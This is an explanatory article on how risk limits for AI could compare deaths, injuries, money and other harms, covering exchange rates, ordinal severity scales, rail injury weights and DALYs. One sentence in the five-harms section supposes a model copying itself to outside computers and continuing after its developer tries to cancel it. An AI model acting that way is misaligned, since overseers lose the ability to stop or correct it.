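# Common metrics for comparing different kinds of AI harm in risk tolerance criteria

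## Why would a limit on AI risk need a common measure of harm?

A risk tolerance criterion is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be before the risk counts as unacceptable. Regulators have used such limits for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. US aviation guidance allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than one chance in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Each of these limits covers one kind of harm, so regulators can set it without weighing that harm against others. An AI system could kill people, drain bank accounts, black out a city or help rig an election, and anyone who wants a single limit for all of these harms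 has to decide how they compare.

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened. Expected harm is the severity of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up across all outcomes. Suppose a regulator caps the expected harm from an AI system at 10 deaths a year. Analysts find a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 5,000 people and a 1-in-100 yearly chance of one that kills 200. The expected harm is 0.001 × 5,000 + 0.01 × 200 = 7 deaths a year, so the system is within the cap.

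Then the analysts find a 1-in-50 yearly chance of a cyberattack that costs $5 billion. That is an expected loss of $100 million a year, which can't be compared directly with a limit set in deaths. To include it, the regulator needs an exchange rate that sets how much of one harm counts as equal to a given amount of another. At $10 million per death, the attack adds the equivalent of 10 deaths, bringing the total to 17, and the system fails. At $50 million per death, it adds 2, bringing the total to 9, and the system passes. The result changes from fail to pass at about $33 million per death, even though the system is the same.

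A common metric is a single unit or scale for measuring different kinds of harm. Every common metric involves exchange rates between those harms, though sometimes they are unstated. For example, a table that puts 100 deaths and $1 billion of damage in the same row has an implied exchange rate of $10 million per death, whether or not anyone intended it.

A shared unit still leaves open how to combine severity with probability. Koessler and colleagues give the example of the Dutch nuclear limit, which allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident with 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for one with 100 deaths, and 1 in a billion for one with 1,000 deaths. The limit counts only deaths, but it is much stricter about accidents that kill many people at once, since the expected deaths it allows are a hundred times lower for the largest of these accidents than for the smallest.

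### Five kinds of harm

Deaths and injuries are the easiest harms to count. A typical case is a terrorist group that builds a biological weapon with a model's help. Koessler and colleagues imagine a company that, by deploying a system, accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk of such a group succeeding.

Economic loss has a natural unit too, which is money. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes criminals who use AI to harvest email addresses, write malware and compose convincing phishing messages, and then hold small firms to ransom. Even when harm is measured in money, the total depends on what one counts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) cites an estimate of about $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That figure includes spending on defence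 but excludes stolen intellectual property. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024.

Infrastructure failure is harder to measure. If a cyberattack cuts power to several cities, an analyst could count the customers without power or the hours the outage lasts. But much of the harm is deaths in hospitals and lost output, which the analyst may already have counted in other categories.

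Damage to democratic institutions has no obvious unit of measurement. For example, a government might use AI for censorship and propaganda before an election and keep opposition voters from the polls. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks, and raised the question of how many deaths would equal systematic voter suppression.

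The remaining harm is loss of control, which means people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, a model might copy itself to outside computers and continue a task after its developer has tried to cancel it. Ziosi and colleagues note that analysts have no relevant historical data for estimating this risk.

### Three jobs for a common metric

People want a common metric for different reasons, and some of those reasons ask much more of it than others.

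The most demanding use of a common measure is to test a system's total risk against one limit, which requires adding up its different risks, a step risk managers call aggregation. According to Ziosi and colleagues, AI developers mostly judge risks one at a time in their safety frameworks, and often leave the combined judgement implicit or omit it. Aggregation is easy when the harms share a unit. US launch regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure, then later merged them into a single limit of 100 in a million, roughly the sum of the three. All three hazards threaten people near the flight path, so the regulators didn't need to convert one kind of harm into another.

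Adding up different kinds of harm requires a rate for converting each one into a common unit. If any rate is missing, the total is only a lower bound. A lower bound can show that a system exceeds the limit, since the harms already counted may be enough to do so, but it can't show that the system is within the limit.

Ranking risks to decide which safeguards come first is easier than setting a limit, because it doesn't require adding different harms into a total. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two safeguards. One would remove a 1% yearly chance of 100 deaths, and the other a 10% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss. The choice is between preventing one expected death a year and preventing $100 million in expected losses. The developer only has to decide whether preventing a death is worth more or less than $100 million. Someone who values it at $5 million and someone who values it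 at $20 million would both choose the second safeguard. When the options are closer in value, the developer needs a narrower range of estimates, and some choices may stay unresolved.

The third job is to keep limits for different harms equally strict. Koessler and colleagues count this among the main arguments for risk thresholds, their term for limits on estimated risk. Thresholds in the same unit can sit at the same level for different risks, so that safety effort goes where it does the most good. Capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do, may by accident end up tighter for one danger than for another. (They concede that risk estimates alone, without any thresholds, could bring the same benefit.)

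Matching limits in this way takes one judgement of equivalence for each pair of harms. If 100 deaths and $1 billion of damage are equally bad, a regulator can allow each the same yearly probability and then test each in its own unit. Philosophers dispute whether every pair of harms has such a matching point, but where one exists, the regulator does not need to add the harms together. Ziosi and colleagues report that established risk management guidance calls for comparable scales but does not require a single value. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that a company state the maximum risk it will accept in each domain, in terms of probability and severity. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm in a separate unit for each domain.

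If each risk has its own limit, five risks that each fall just below their limits will all pass, although together they may come to nearly five times what any one limit allows. A regulator can respond by tightening every limit, but how far to tighten depends on how many risks there are and whether they tend to occur together.

### Why class numbers do not add up

Many risk tables don't use units. They sort harms into severity classes, which are bands numbered from 1 to 5 on a graded scale, usually defined separately for each kind of harm. Whether it makes sense to add or average these numbers depends on the type of scale, a classification that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced in the 1940s.

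An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race, which don't show how far apart the runners were. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, like temperature in Celsius. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, like weight, dollars or deaths, so it makes sense to say that one amount is twice another.

*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) describes Stevens's test, which checks whether a result still holds when the numbers are rewritten in an equally legitimate way. A conclusion about length, for example, should hold in both inches and centimetres. On an ordinal scale, any new labels that keep the order are equally legitimate. Suppose one AI system has harms in classes 5 and 1, and another has harms in classes 4 and 3. The sums are 6 and 7, so the second system looks worse. If the five classes are relabelled 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the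 order stays the same, but the sums become 10,001 and 1,100, and the first system looks far worse.

An interval scale is safer, but its values still can't be meaningfully added. Two readings of 10°C sum to less than one reading of 25°C, but in Fahrenheit the same readings are 50, 50 and 77, and the pair sums to more. Testing total harm against a limit therefore requires a ratio scale, on which zero means no harm.

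The error can be large. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts divided 100 percentage points among five severity classes, and the results include a mean class for each risk. For financial loss, class 1 means under $10,000, class 3 means $1 million to $100 million, and class 5 starts at $100 billion. A loss certain to fall in class 3 has a mean of 3, and so does an even chance of class 1 or class 5. But the expected loss in the second case is at least $50 billion, 500 times the class 3 maximum. The published results contain a milder case. Dangerous AI capabilities and competitive dynamics between developers both score 3.49, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and competitive dynamics 16.6%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference may not be real, but the mean would hide it even if it were. That is a good reason to publish the probabilities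 with the mean, as Saeri and colleagues did.

Severity and frequency classes can also put risks in the wrong order, even when there is only one kind of harm. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example that uses a US military risk matrix, a grid that crosses severity classes with frequency classes and gives each cell a rating. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably fall in the top frequency class, but the first gets the lowest severity class and a medium rating, while the second gets a high rating. Over a week, the leak rated medium loses 52.5 pounds of fuel, more than five times as much as the leak rated high.

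How often this happens with real data is less clear. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, built a matrix for infections from blood transfusions in Canada. Risks within the "low" class differed by a factor of 1,000, although that figure rests partly on severity values they assigned by judgement. They found no reversed ranking among the actual infections and had to generate extra data points to produce one. They advise continuing to use matrices to inform decisions, but not to determine them. Adding risk levels is harder to defend, because the international standard they quote warns that no particular number of low risks equals a medium one, and that levels of risk are hard to combine or compare across different kinds of consequence.

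Some statisticians object to treating Stevens's scheme as a rulebook. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that its users ignore both old criticisms and newer developments in data analysis. Even so, adding class numbers assumes that each step up the scale is the same amount of harm, and the dollar bands above show how wrong that can be. Converting each class back into the quantity it represents before adding avoids this problem. The conversion is simple within the money column, but adding across columns again requires an exchange rate.

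### Choosing the type of harm

According to Koessler and colleagues, a regulator or company setting an AI risk threshold must decide what type of risk it covers before choosing a unit or deciding how much risk is acceptable. They suggest dividing risks by type of harm, such as fatalities, injuries and economic damage. These could be divided further by route, with separate thresholds for deaths from biological attacks, chemical attacks and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This makes sense where the data are better for some routes than for others. But each threshold then covers a smaller share of the overall risk, so it should be stricter, other things equal.

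A threshold can define severity by an event that may lead to harm, such as the acquisition of a biological weapon, rather than by the final harm. The probability of such an event is usually easier to estimate, but Koessler and colleagues think the right limit is even harder to choose.

They also list settings that a threshold has to specify besides the unit, including the time window, the geographic area and which effects count. A 12-month window would suit the business cycle but could miss a weapon that takes years to develop. Harm from AI could occur anywhere in the world, whereas the US nuclear limits cover people within 1 mile or 50 miles of a plant. A threshold that counts only direct effects would leave out workers who lose their jobs to AI. Two limits that both count deaths can therefore differ in strictness if their other settings differ.

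Koessler and colleagues do not propose a dollar value for a death. They list the value of a human life among the hard normative judgements that a threshold requires, and note that companies already make such judgements implicitly whenever they release a model. Because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, they want thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They suggest that regulators and companies may want to start with harms that are relatively easy to measure, such as fatalities. They think thresholds should still cover discrimination, disinformation and societal disruption, which are harder to measure, but someone must first develop suitable metrics for them.

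## How do safety industries count injuries as fractions of a death?

A limit that counts only deaths leaves out much of the harm in a typical accident, because most accidents injure more people than they kill. Safety regulators therefore count each injury as a fraction of a death, known as a fatality equivalent. Britain's railways add up these fractions in a measure called Fatalities and Weighted Injuries (FWI). According to the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), rail companies use FWI to track safety and to estimate risk, which they calculate as the frequency of an event times its consequence.

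The RSSB publishes two sets of weights, based on the injury categories in the 1995 and 2013 editions of Britain's accident-reporting regulations. In the 1995 set, one death equals 10 major injuries, 200 class 1 minor injuries or 1,000 class 2 minor injuries. A major injury is on the regulations' list or keeps the person in hospital for more than 24 hours. A class 1 minor injury sends a passenger to hospital from the scene or keeps a worker off normal duties for more than three days. Class 2 covers all other physical injuries.

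The industry moved to the 2013 set on 21 January 2021, mainly to match the current regulations, according to RSSB's *Evaluating Safety through Fatalities Weighted Injuries* (2021). One death now equals 8 specified injuries, 40 severe hospital injuries, 100 severe seven-day injuries or 1,000 non-severe injuries. Specified injuries include amputations and most fractures, but the category covers only staff on duty. Any injury for which a passenger goes straight from the accident to hospital counts as a severe hospital injury. Seven-day injuries keep a worker off normal duties for more than a week.

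### One derailment, two scores

Suppose a train derails and kills one person. The table uses both sets of weights to score all the casualties, including passengers in shock, whom the railway also counts.

| Casualties | Number | 2013 weights | 1995 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| On-duty staff with broken legs | 2 | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| Passengers who go to hospital and stay more than 24 hours | 4 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
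| Passengers who go to hospital with cuts and leave the same day | 16 | 0.400 | 0.080 |
| Staff off work for 10 days with a strained back | 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Passengers with bruises who go straight home | 50 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Passengers with no injury but in shock | 100 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| **Total** | | **1.910** | **2.235** |

The new score is about 15% lower for the same accident. Most of the drop comes from the lower weight for shock. In the 1995 set, anyone in shock after a train accident counts as 1/200 of a death. In the 2013 set, a passenger in shock counts as 1/1,000, and only staff who miss more than seven days of work get a higher weight. A long hospital stay now counts for a quarter of what it did, while a short visit counts for five times as much. If all 20 hospital patients had gone home the same day, the old total would have been 1.855, slightly below the new one.

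Broad categories also produce odd results for individuals. A passenger who loses a leg counts as 0.025 deaths, while a guard with the same injury counts as 0.125. The passenger weight may be about right on average, because most hospital visits after rail accidents are for milder injuries. But it would be far too low for a chemical release that left most of the people it sent to hospital with permanent lung damage.

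The rail industry's safety database keeps both scores for every casualty. Chenneour-Adams's *RIDDOR 2013 Injury definitions* explains that the original FWI field still follows the 1995 definitions so that existing reports keep working. An analyst who compared an old total with a new one could therefore mistake a change in definitions for a change in safety. Changes to the reporting rules have the same effect. In April 2012 the threshold for reporting a worker's lesser injuries rose from more than three days off work to more than seven, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises care when comparing years in *Effect on RIDDOR statistics following recent legal and system changes*. Anyone who writes a limit in fatality equivalents has to specify the injury definitions too, and recalculate the limit if they change.

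### The European and American fractions

European rail regulators use a simpler measure that leaves out minor injuries and shock. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Fatalities and weighted serious injuries (FWSIs)* counts one serious injury as 0.1 deaths, a ratio the European Commission adopted in 2009. If the two staff with broken legs and the four long-stay passengers qualify as seriously injured, the derailment scores 1.6.

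Britain's rail regulator still uses this rule in a risk tolerance criterion. The Office of Rail and Road's *Common Safety Indicators* (2026) compares recent harm with a maximum tolerable level for each group of people. For all groups together, the maximum is 120 weighted deaths and serious injuries per billion train-kilometres, and the average for 2020 to 2024 was 29.44. Passengers exceeded one of their two maximums, the one per passenger-kilometre, but meeting either is enough. The only group to fail the first check was "others", meaning people who are not passengers, staff, level crossing users or trespassers. Its maximum is 7.00, but its figure was 11.64 in 2024 and averaged 7.83 over five years. The group still passed because the procedure allows the average to exceed the maximum by up to 20%, to 8.40.

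The regulator set its maximum levels using 2004 to 2009 data with the same 0.1 weight, so the test is less sensitive to that weight than it looks. If the ratio of serious injuries to deaths stays the same, doubling the weight raises the old and new figures by the same percentage, and the result doesn't change. A limit on AI risk would have no such data behind it, so an error in the weight would directly affect the result.

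If the "others" average had exceeded 8.40, the regulator would have looked at the worst accident of the five years. If that accident was worse than any in the data behind the limit, the regulator would have removed it and recalculated. This prevents one extreme accident from deciding the result, but it would be a poor rule for AI, where rare catastrophes are a large part of the concern.

Apart from that exception, the measure treats 30 deaths in one accident the same as 30 deaths in separate accidents, unlike the Dutch nuclear limit, which is much stricter about large accidents. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) reports some public support for equal treatment. In a 1994 study of 222 London Underground users, 67% disagreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate ones. However, many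 doubted that spending could prevent such unpredictable accidents, so their answers partly reflect what they thought would work. The question also covered at most 30 deaths, far fewer than in a pandemic.

US transport agencies use a finer scale. They grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a medical system based mainly on how much an injury threatens life, and assign each grade a fraction of a death. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Treatment of the Values of Life and Injury in Economic Analysis* lists these examples and fractions.

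| Grade | Example injuries | Fraction of a death |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Sprained finger, first-degree burn | 0.003 |
| Moderate | Brief concussion, closed pelvic fracture | 0.047 |
| Serious | Several broken ribs, amputated hand | 0.105 |
| Severe | Ruptured spleen, crushed leg | 0.266 |
| Critical | Severed spinal cord, extensive third-degree burns | 0.593 |

*Crash Cost Methodology 2025*, from the US truck and bus safety regulator (FMCSA), still uses these fractions, which the US Department of Transportation listed as early as 2011. Agencies multiply each fraction by the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets that value at $14.2 million, so preventing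 one serious injury is worth about $1.5 million.

The grades are based on the threat to life, so they can be a poor guide to lasting harm. A ruptured spleen counts two and a half times as much as an amputated hand, though a patient may recover fully from the rupture and will never regain the hand. The FAA also tells analysts to add up the fractions when one person has several injuries, so a survivor with two critical injuries counts as 1.186 deaths, more than a person who died.

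The word "serious" also covers different injuries in different industries, which explains much of the spread in their fractions. A serious injury counts as 0.1 of a death on European railways, 0.105 on the US medical scale and 0.253 in US aviation. Aviation records usually distinguish only serious and minor injuries, and "serious" there typically covers all four grades from moderate to critical. The FAA therefore takes a simple average of the fractions for those grades, which gives the 0.253. That would be right if the four grades were equally common. If 80% of the injuries were moderate, 15% serious, 4% severe and 1% critical, the average would be about 0.07.

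### Where the weights come from

Early British weights were largely convention. Hopkin and O'Reilly (1993), in *Revaluation of the Cost of Road Accident Casualties*, describe the allowances for pain, grief and suffering that a researcher named Dawson set in 1967: £5,000 for a death, £200 for a serious injury and nothing for a slight one. Dawson chose £5,000 because it was the smallest figure that stopped a pensioner's death from counting as a gain to the economy, but the £200 was arbitrary. In 1971 Dawson raised the allowance for a serious injury to £500 and kept the £5,000 for a death, so the serious injury allowance rose from 4% of the allowance for a death to 10%.

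The Department of Transport wanted a firmer basis, so in 1991 it had interviewers question a national sample about injuries described on cards. They gave one group a standard gamble, in which respondents imagined having an injury that would leave them permanently disabled. A treatment would restore them to full health if it worked and kill them if it failed. The interviewers asked what risk of failure would make it hardest to decide whether to have the treatment. Someone who answers 15% is treating the injury as 0.15 of a death, because a 15% chance of death is as bad to them as the certainty of the injury.

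On average, respondents put an injury with full recovery in three to four months at 0.020 of a death, and one with some permanent disability at 0.151. The researchers treated paraplegia and severe brain damage as equal to death because respondents ranked them about as bad. They weighted each type of injury by how often it occurs among serious road casualties, which gave an overall figure of 0.095 of a death.

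That last step makes the result specific to British roads around 1990. The interviewers had shown respondents an earlier estimate of how common each injury was, and the same answers average about 0.117 when weighted by those frequencies. An AI-assisted chemical attack would cause a different mix of injuries, so the road figure would not apply even if people's views of each injury stayed the same.

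The interviewers asked a second group how much they would pay each year for a safety device that cut their risk of a given injury. This method put the average serious injury at 0.33 to 0.38 of a death, three to four times the first result. For the injury with full recovery in a few months, the second result was ten times the first. Jones-Lee and Spackman point out that preventing six such injuries would then be worth more than preventing a death, which they call "simply not credible". Respondents also offered only about 20% more for a risk reduction three times as large. Many seemed to have a fixed sum in mind for safety, whatever the device did.

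The department therefore relied on the gambles. For an injury with a slow but full recovery, however, 75% of respondents refused any added risk of death, so the median weight was zero. Some may have thought the injury too mild to justify any risk, while others may have rejected the idea of gambling with their lives. A 1997 study attached some risk of death to both treatments to avoid this problem. For a similar injury, the mean answer implies a weight of about 0.04 and the median about 0.01, so the weight still depends heavily on which average the analyst uses.

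Hopkin and O'Reilly describe a parallel project in which specialists in health care and economics scored the same injury cards on scales of health and quality of life. An independent economist reviewed both sets of results and suggested consensus values. With lost earnings and medical costs added, the official value of preventing a serious road injury was just over 10% of the value of preventing a death, and the value for a slight injury was just under 1%.

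The US fractions are based on estimates of the quality and length of life lost to a typical injury of each grade. The FAA traces them to a 2010 study by Spicer and Miller of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health or a longer time in worse health. Ratios that include economic costs differ. An older set, in *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars*, puts a serious injury at 0.081 of a death and a critical one at 0.668.

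Whiplash shows how much a weight can depend on where the category boundary falls. British road statistics class it as slight, although most people in the pilot survey thought it about as bad as a serious injury that takes more than a year to heal. Respondents valued preventing minor cuts and bruises alone at little more than £100 per case, but with whiplash included, the department set the value of a slight injury at £6,080. If officials moved whiplash to the serious category and kept the old weights, each case would rise from about 0.01 deaths to about 0.1, and recorded harm would increase even if the injuries stayed the same. If they recalculated the weights, those for both categories would fall, because whiplash is worse than the average slight injury and milder than the average serious one.

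The rail industry body RSSB tried to establish its own weights in *The Weighting of Non-Fatal Injuries (T440)*, a project from 2007 to 2008 that aimed to develop fatality equivalents "with clear robust justification". The full report is available only with registration. Jones-Lee and Spackman discuss an internet survey on rail injuries and trauma that the RSSB commissioned in 2007, but they don't explicitly link it to T440. They conclude that its results raised serious doubts about whether online surveys can handle questions this complex. The survey is therefore weak support for precise weights, whatever T440 recommended.

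### Shock, illness and harms without casualties

The railway example shows that psychological harm can be measured on the same scale as deaths, at least for administrative purposes. But the weights are crude, since a passenger who develops years of post-traumatic stress counts as 0.001 deaths, the same as one who is shaken for an afternoon. Jones-Lee and Spackman suggest adding post-traumatic stress to the injury descriptions used in surveys, which would give these weights a better basis. The Office of Rail and Road describes FWI as combining deaths with physical injuries and does not mention shock.

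Applying the shock weight to AI would create a problem of scale, because the weight was chosen for events like derailments, which only a limited number of people can be in or near. If an AI system spread a convincing fake warning of a nuclear attack and terrified a million people, the railway weight would make their shock equivalent to 1,000 deaths. People would disagree about whether that figure is reasonable, and nobody had such an event in mind when choosing the weight.

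Harms with no casualties score zero on FWI, so a rigged election or the theft of a billion dollars adds nothing unless someone is hurt or in shock. US crash costs cover accidents in which nobody is hurt, but only by converting everything to money. FMCSA puts the average cost of a commercial vehicle crash at $49,261 without injuries and $15.2 million with a death, so one fatal crash counts as much as about 309 crashes without injuries. Researchers could ask voters what risk of death they would accept to keep their elections free. The answers would show how much each voter values free elections, but there is no obvious way to convert them into a measure of the harm to a country.

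The method can handle long-term illness better than the existing records can. The standard gamble already covers permanent disability, and a card could also describe chronic lung disease. But official injury statistics leave out deaths from disease, as HSE (2025) notes, and the railway counts a death only if it comes within a year of the accident. A passenger who breathes in a carcinogen, spends a night in hospital and dies of cancer ten years later would count as 0.025 deaths in the 2013 figures. Even with complete records, a count of deaths would give the same weight to the death of a 20-year-old and that of an 80-year-old, though the 20-year-old loses far more years of life.

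## Can lost years of healthy life serve as the common unit?

Health agencies allow for the victims' ages by counting lost years instead of deaths. Their usual unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to early death or to ill health. The total for any hazard has two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Analysts calculate the first part by multiplying the number of deaths by the years each person could still have expected to live. They calculate the second by multiplying the number of people who fall ill by the length of the illness in years and by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for good health to 1 for a state as bad as death. "Disability" here means any loss of good health, including a short illness.

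The World Health Organization (WHO) uses rotavirus, a stomach infection, as an example in its *Guidelines for drinking-water quality*. In rich countries, 97.5% of cases cause a week of mild diarrhoea, with a weight of 0.1, and 2.5% cause a week of severe diarrhoea, with a weight of 0.23. In 0.015% of cases, a very young child dies and loses 70 years. The average case therefore amounts to 0.0019 + 0.0001 + 0.0105 = 0.0125 DALYs. Deaths make up 84% of that, although only about 1 case in 6,700 is fatal.

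The result depends on the life expectancy in the formula. According to Our World in Data's *Burden of disease*, WHO's global figures assume a life expectancy at birth of 92 years. If each rotavirus death counted as 92 lost years instead of 70, the average case would rise to 0.0158 DALYs, about a quarter more.

Suppose terrorists use an AI model to make a pathogen that kills 1,000 people. On a life expectancy schedule like WHO's, a 20-year-old can expect roughly 72 more years and an 80-year-old roughly 14. The deaths would therefore amount to about 72,000 DALYs if all the victims were 20, but only 14,000 if they were all 80. Under a limit set in DALYs, the attack that killed 20-year-olds would count as about five times as severe.

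QALYs, the unit behind the US injury fractions, measure the health people have, so more is better. Two years at half quality count as one QALY. Economists use QALYs mostly to judge medical treatments, but they can also count the QALYs lost to a hazard. That number may differ from the hazard's DALY total, because a DALY calculation compares the age at each death with a standard lifespan, while a QALY calculation usually starts from the health and life expectancy of the people affected. The death of someone with a chronic illness may therefore count as fewer lost QALYs than DALYs.

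### Where the disability weights come from

Most DALY estimates rely on weights from the Global Burden of Disease studies, which began with a project for the World Bank in the early 1990s. According to *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, a panel of public health experts first gave weights to six classes of disability, based on how far a condition limits daily activities.

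A 1996 revision used the person trade-off, which asks how many people in one group would have to be helped to match the benefit of helping a fixed number in another. Suppose a respondent thinks that giving 1,000 healthy people an extra year does as much good as giving 2,000 blind people an extra year. A year with blindness is then worth half a healthy year, so the weight is 0.5. According to *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*, the panel rated 22 conditions and placed the rest by analogy. Most of its members came from high-income countries.

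The method drew heavy criticism because anyone who answers with a number above 1,000 accepts that extending a blind person's life does less good than extending a sighted person's.

For the 2010 round, Salomon and colleagues replaced the expert panel with members of the public and asked a simpler question. Respondents read short descriptions of two people's health and chose the healthier person. The researchers ran surveys in the United States, Peru, Bangladesh, Indonesia and Tanzania, plus an open internet survey that drew people from 167 countries, according to *Estimating distributions of health state severity for the global burden of disease*.

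Statisticians can estimate how far apart two conditions are from how often people disagree about which person is healthier. The conditions are far apart if nearly everyone picks the same person, and close together if the answers split evenly. But this gives only an interval scale, with no fixed points for full health and death. To add those points, the researchers asked respondents to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent a particular illness. This question is close to the earlier person trade-off method, so the newer weights still depend partly on people's judgements about such trade-offs.

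*Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) updated the weights with web surveys from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. These surveys reached 30,660 people and covered 255 health states, according to *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*. The 2021 round drew on surveys in all nine countries, and *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* notes that each health state's description had at most 35 words. A later round, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries*, extends the estimates to 2023.

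Many common conditions have low weights. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* (Haagsma and Charalampous, 2024) reports a lowest weight of 0.007 from a Dutch survey of 3,994 people. Low back pain averages 0.096 in the 2021 round, with an uncertainty interval from 0.065 to 0.132, so the top of the range is about twice the bottom.

Even small changes in a weight can matter when a condition is common. *Assessing the impact of health-care access* recalculated the weight for back pain to account for differences in access to treatment. The global average rose from 0.096 to 0.102, which moved back pain from eighth to fifth among the world's causes of lost healthy life in 2020. National figures ranged from 0.092 in Iceland to 0.118 in the Central African Republic. But the interval for the global change runs from a 15.5% fall to a 42% rise, so the new ranking is uncertain.

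One set of weights also may not suit every population. Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016), in *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, derived weights from paired comparisons made by residents of Lavender Hill, a poor part of Cape Town, and these differed significantly from the global set. Some of the variation between studies may come from differences in method. Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues (2014), in *Review of disability weight studies*, found that researchers had used different panels, descriptions and valuation techniques. A limit in DALYs would therefore have to specify its set of weights as well as its life expectancy table.

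Under the US aviation rule, a survivor with two critical injuries counts as 1.186 deaths. The Global Burden of Disease studies handle multiple conditions better. *The epidemiology and burden of ten mental disorders* describes a correction for people who have several conditions at once. A common approach is to multiply together the share of health that each condition leaves. Two injuries that each leave 40.7% of full health would together leave about 17%, for a combined weight of 0.83.

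### The drinking-water limit

WHO's drinking-water guidelines set a risk tolerance criterion of one millionth of a disability-adjusted life year (DALY) per person per year. For a city of a million people, that is one DALY a year, or about one small child's death every 70 years if the water did no other harm.

WHO treats its limit of one millionth of a DALY per person per year as roughly equal to a 1 in 100,000 lifetime risk of cancer, the level it uses to set limits for chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA. Over 70 years, the DALY limit allows 70 millionths of a DALY per person, so the comparison implies that one case of cancer equals about 7 DALYs.

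The limit is still current. Water Online's *WHO Unveils Third Addendum To Guidelines For Drinking-Water Quality* (2026) reports that WHO released the fourth edition of the guidelines with a third addendum in June 2026, replacing the 2022 version, and has started work on a fifth edition. NHMRC's *Microbial health-based targets*, part of Australia's national water guidelines, uses the same limit to set how much treatment water needs.

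Water companies can't measure DALYs in tap water, so WHO converts its DALY limit into a treatment standard. Its example for Cryptosporidium, a parasite that causes diarrhoea, assumes that each case causes 0.0015 DALYs. Dividing the limit of one millionth of a DALY per person per year by that figure gives a tolerable risk of illness of about 1 in 1,500 per person per year. About 70% of infected people fall ill, and each organism swallowed has a 20% chance of causing an infection. For a person who drinks a litre of unboiled water a day, the limit works out at one organism in 79,000 litres. If the river contains 10 organisms per litre, treatment must remove 99.99987% of them.

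The same limit allows different rates of illness for different diseases. A case of Campylobacter, a bacterial infection that occasionally has serious long-term effects, causes about three times as many DALYs as a case of Cryptosporidium. The tolerable risk of illness from Campylobacter is therefore about a third as high, at 1 in 4,600 per year.

The same DALY limit can also require very different levels of water treatment for the same germ. A thousand cases of rotavirus diarrhoea cause 14 DALYs in high-income regions and 480 in low-income regions, where more children die of it. The share of people who can catch it is also almost three times as high in developing countries. Because of these differences, water there must end up about 100 times cleaner to meet the limit. WHO accepts that this may be unrealistic in some places, and says a limit 10 or 100 times looser may make sense where people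 face much larger risks of disease from other sources.

Some of WHO's choices would work badly for AI. WHO applies the limit to each hazard separately because it expects one hazard to dominate at a time, but an AI system could pose several large risks at once. WHO also leaves major storms and floods out of its averages and handles them through emergency plans, because treating water every day as if there were a flood would be expensive. That exception would suit AI badly, as would the British rail rule that can drop the worst accident.

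The calculation also needs good data at each step. For germs, researchers have fed known doses to healthy volunteers and recorded how many became infected. For chemicals, WHO says gaps in knowledge have limited the use of DALYs in practice. A developer applying a DALY limit to biological attacks would need to estimate how much its model raises the chance of an attack, and there is no comparable experiment for measuring that.

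### Future years, age and disability

The early Global Burden of Disease studies discounted future years by 3% a year, much as economists discount future money. At that rate, the 72 years lost when a 20-year-old dies count as about 29.5, and the 14 lost when an 80-year-old dies count as about 11.4. The younger death then counts as 2.6 times as bad, instead of five times.

Supporters of discounting argue that analysts should discount health and costs alike. If analysts discount only costs, a health programme can look better the longer a government delays it, because its discounted cost falls while its health benefit stays the same. Opponents reply that a healthy year is worth the same whenever someone lives it. The question matters for any limit on AI harm that covers several decades, since at a 3% annual discount rate a death 50 years from now counts for less than a quarter of a death today.

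The early studies also gave extra weight to years in young adulthood, partly because children and older people often depend on adults of that age. Critics objected that this values people by their usefulness to others. The 2010 round dropped both the age weights and the discounting.

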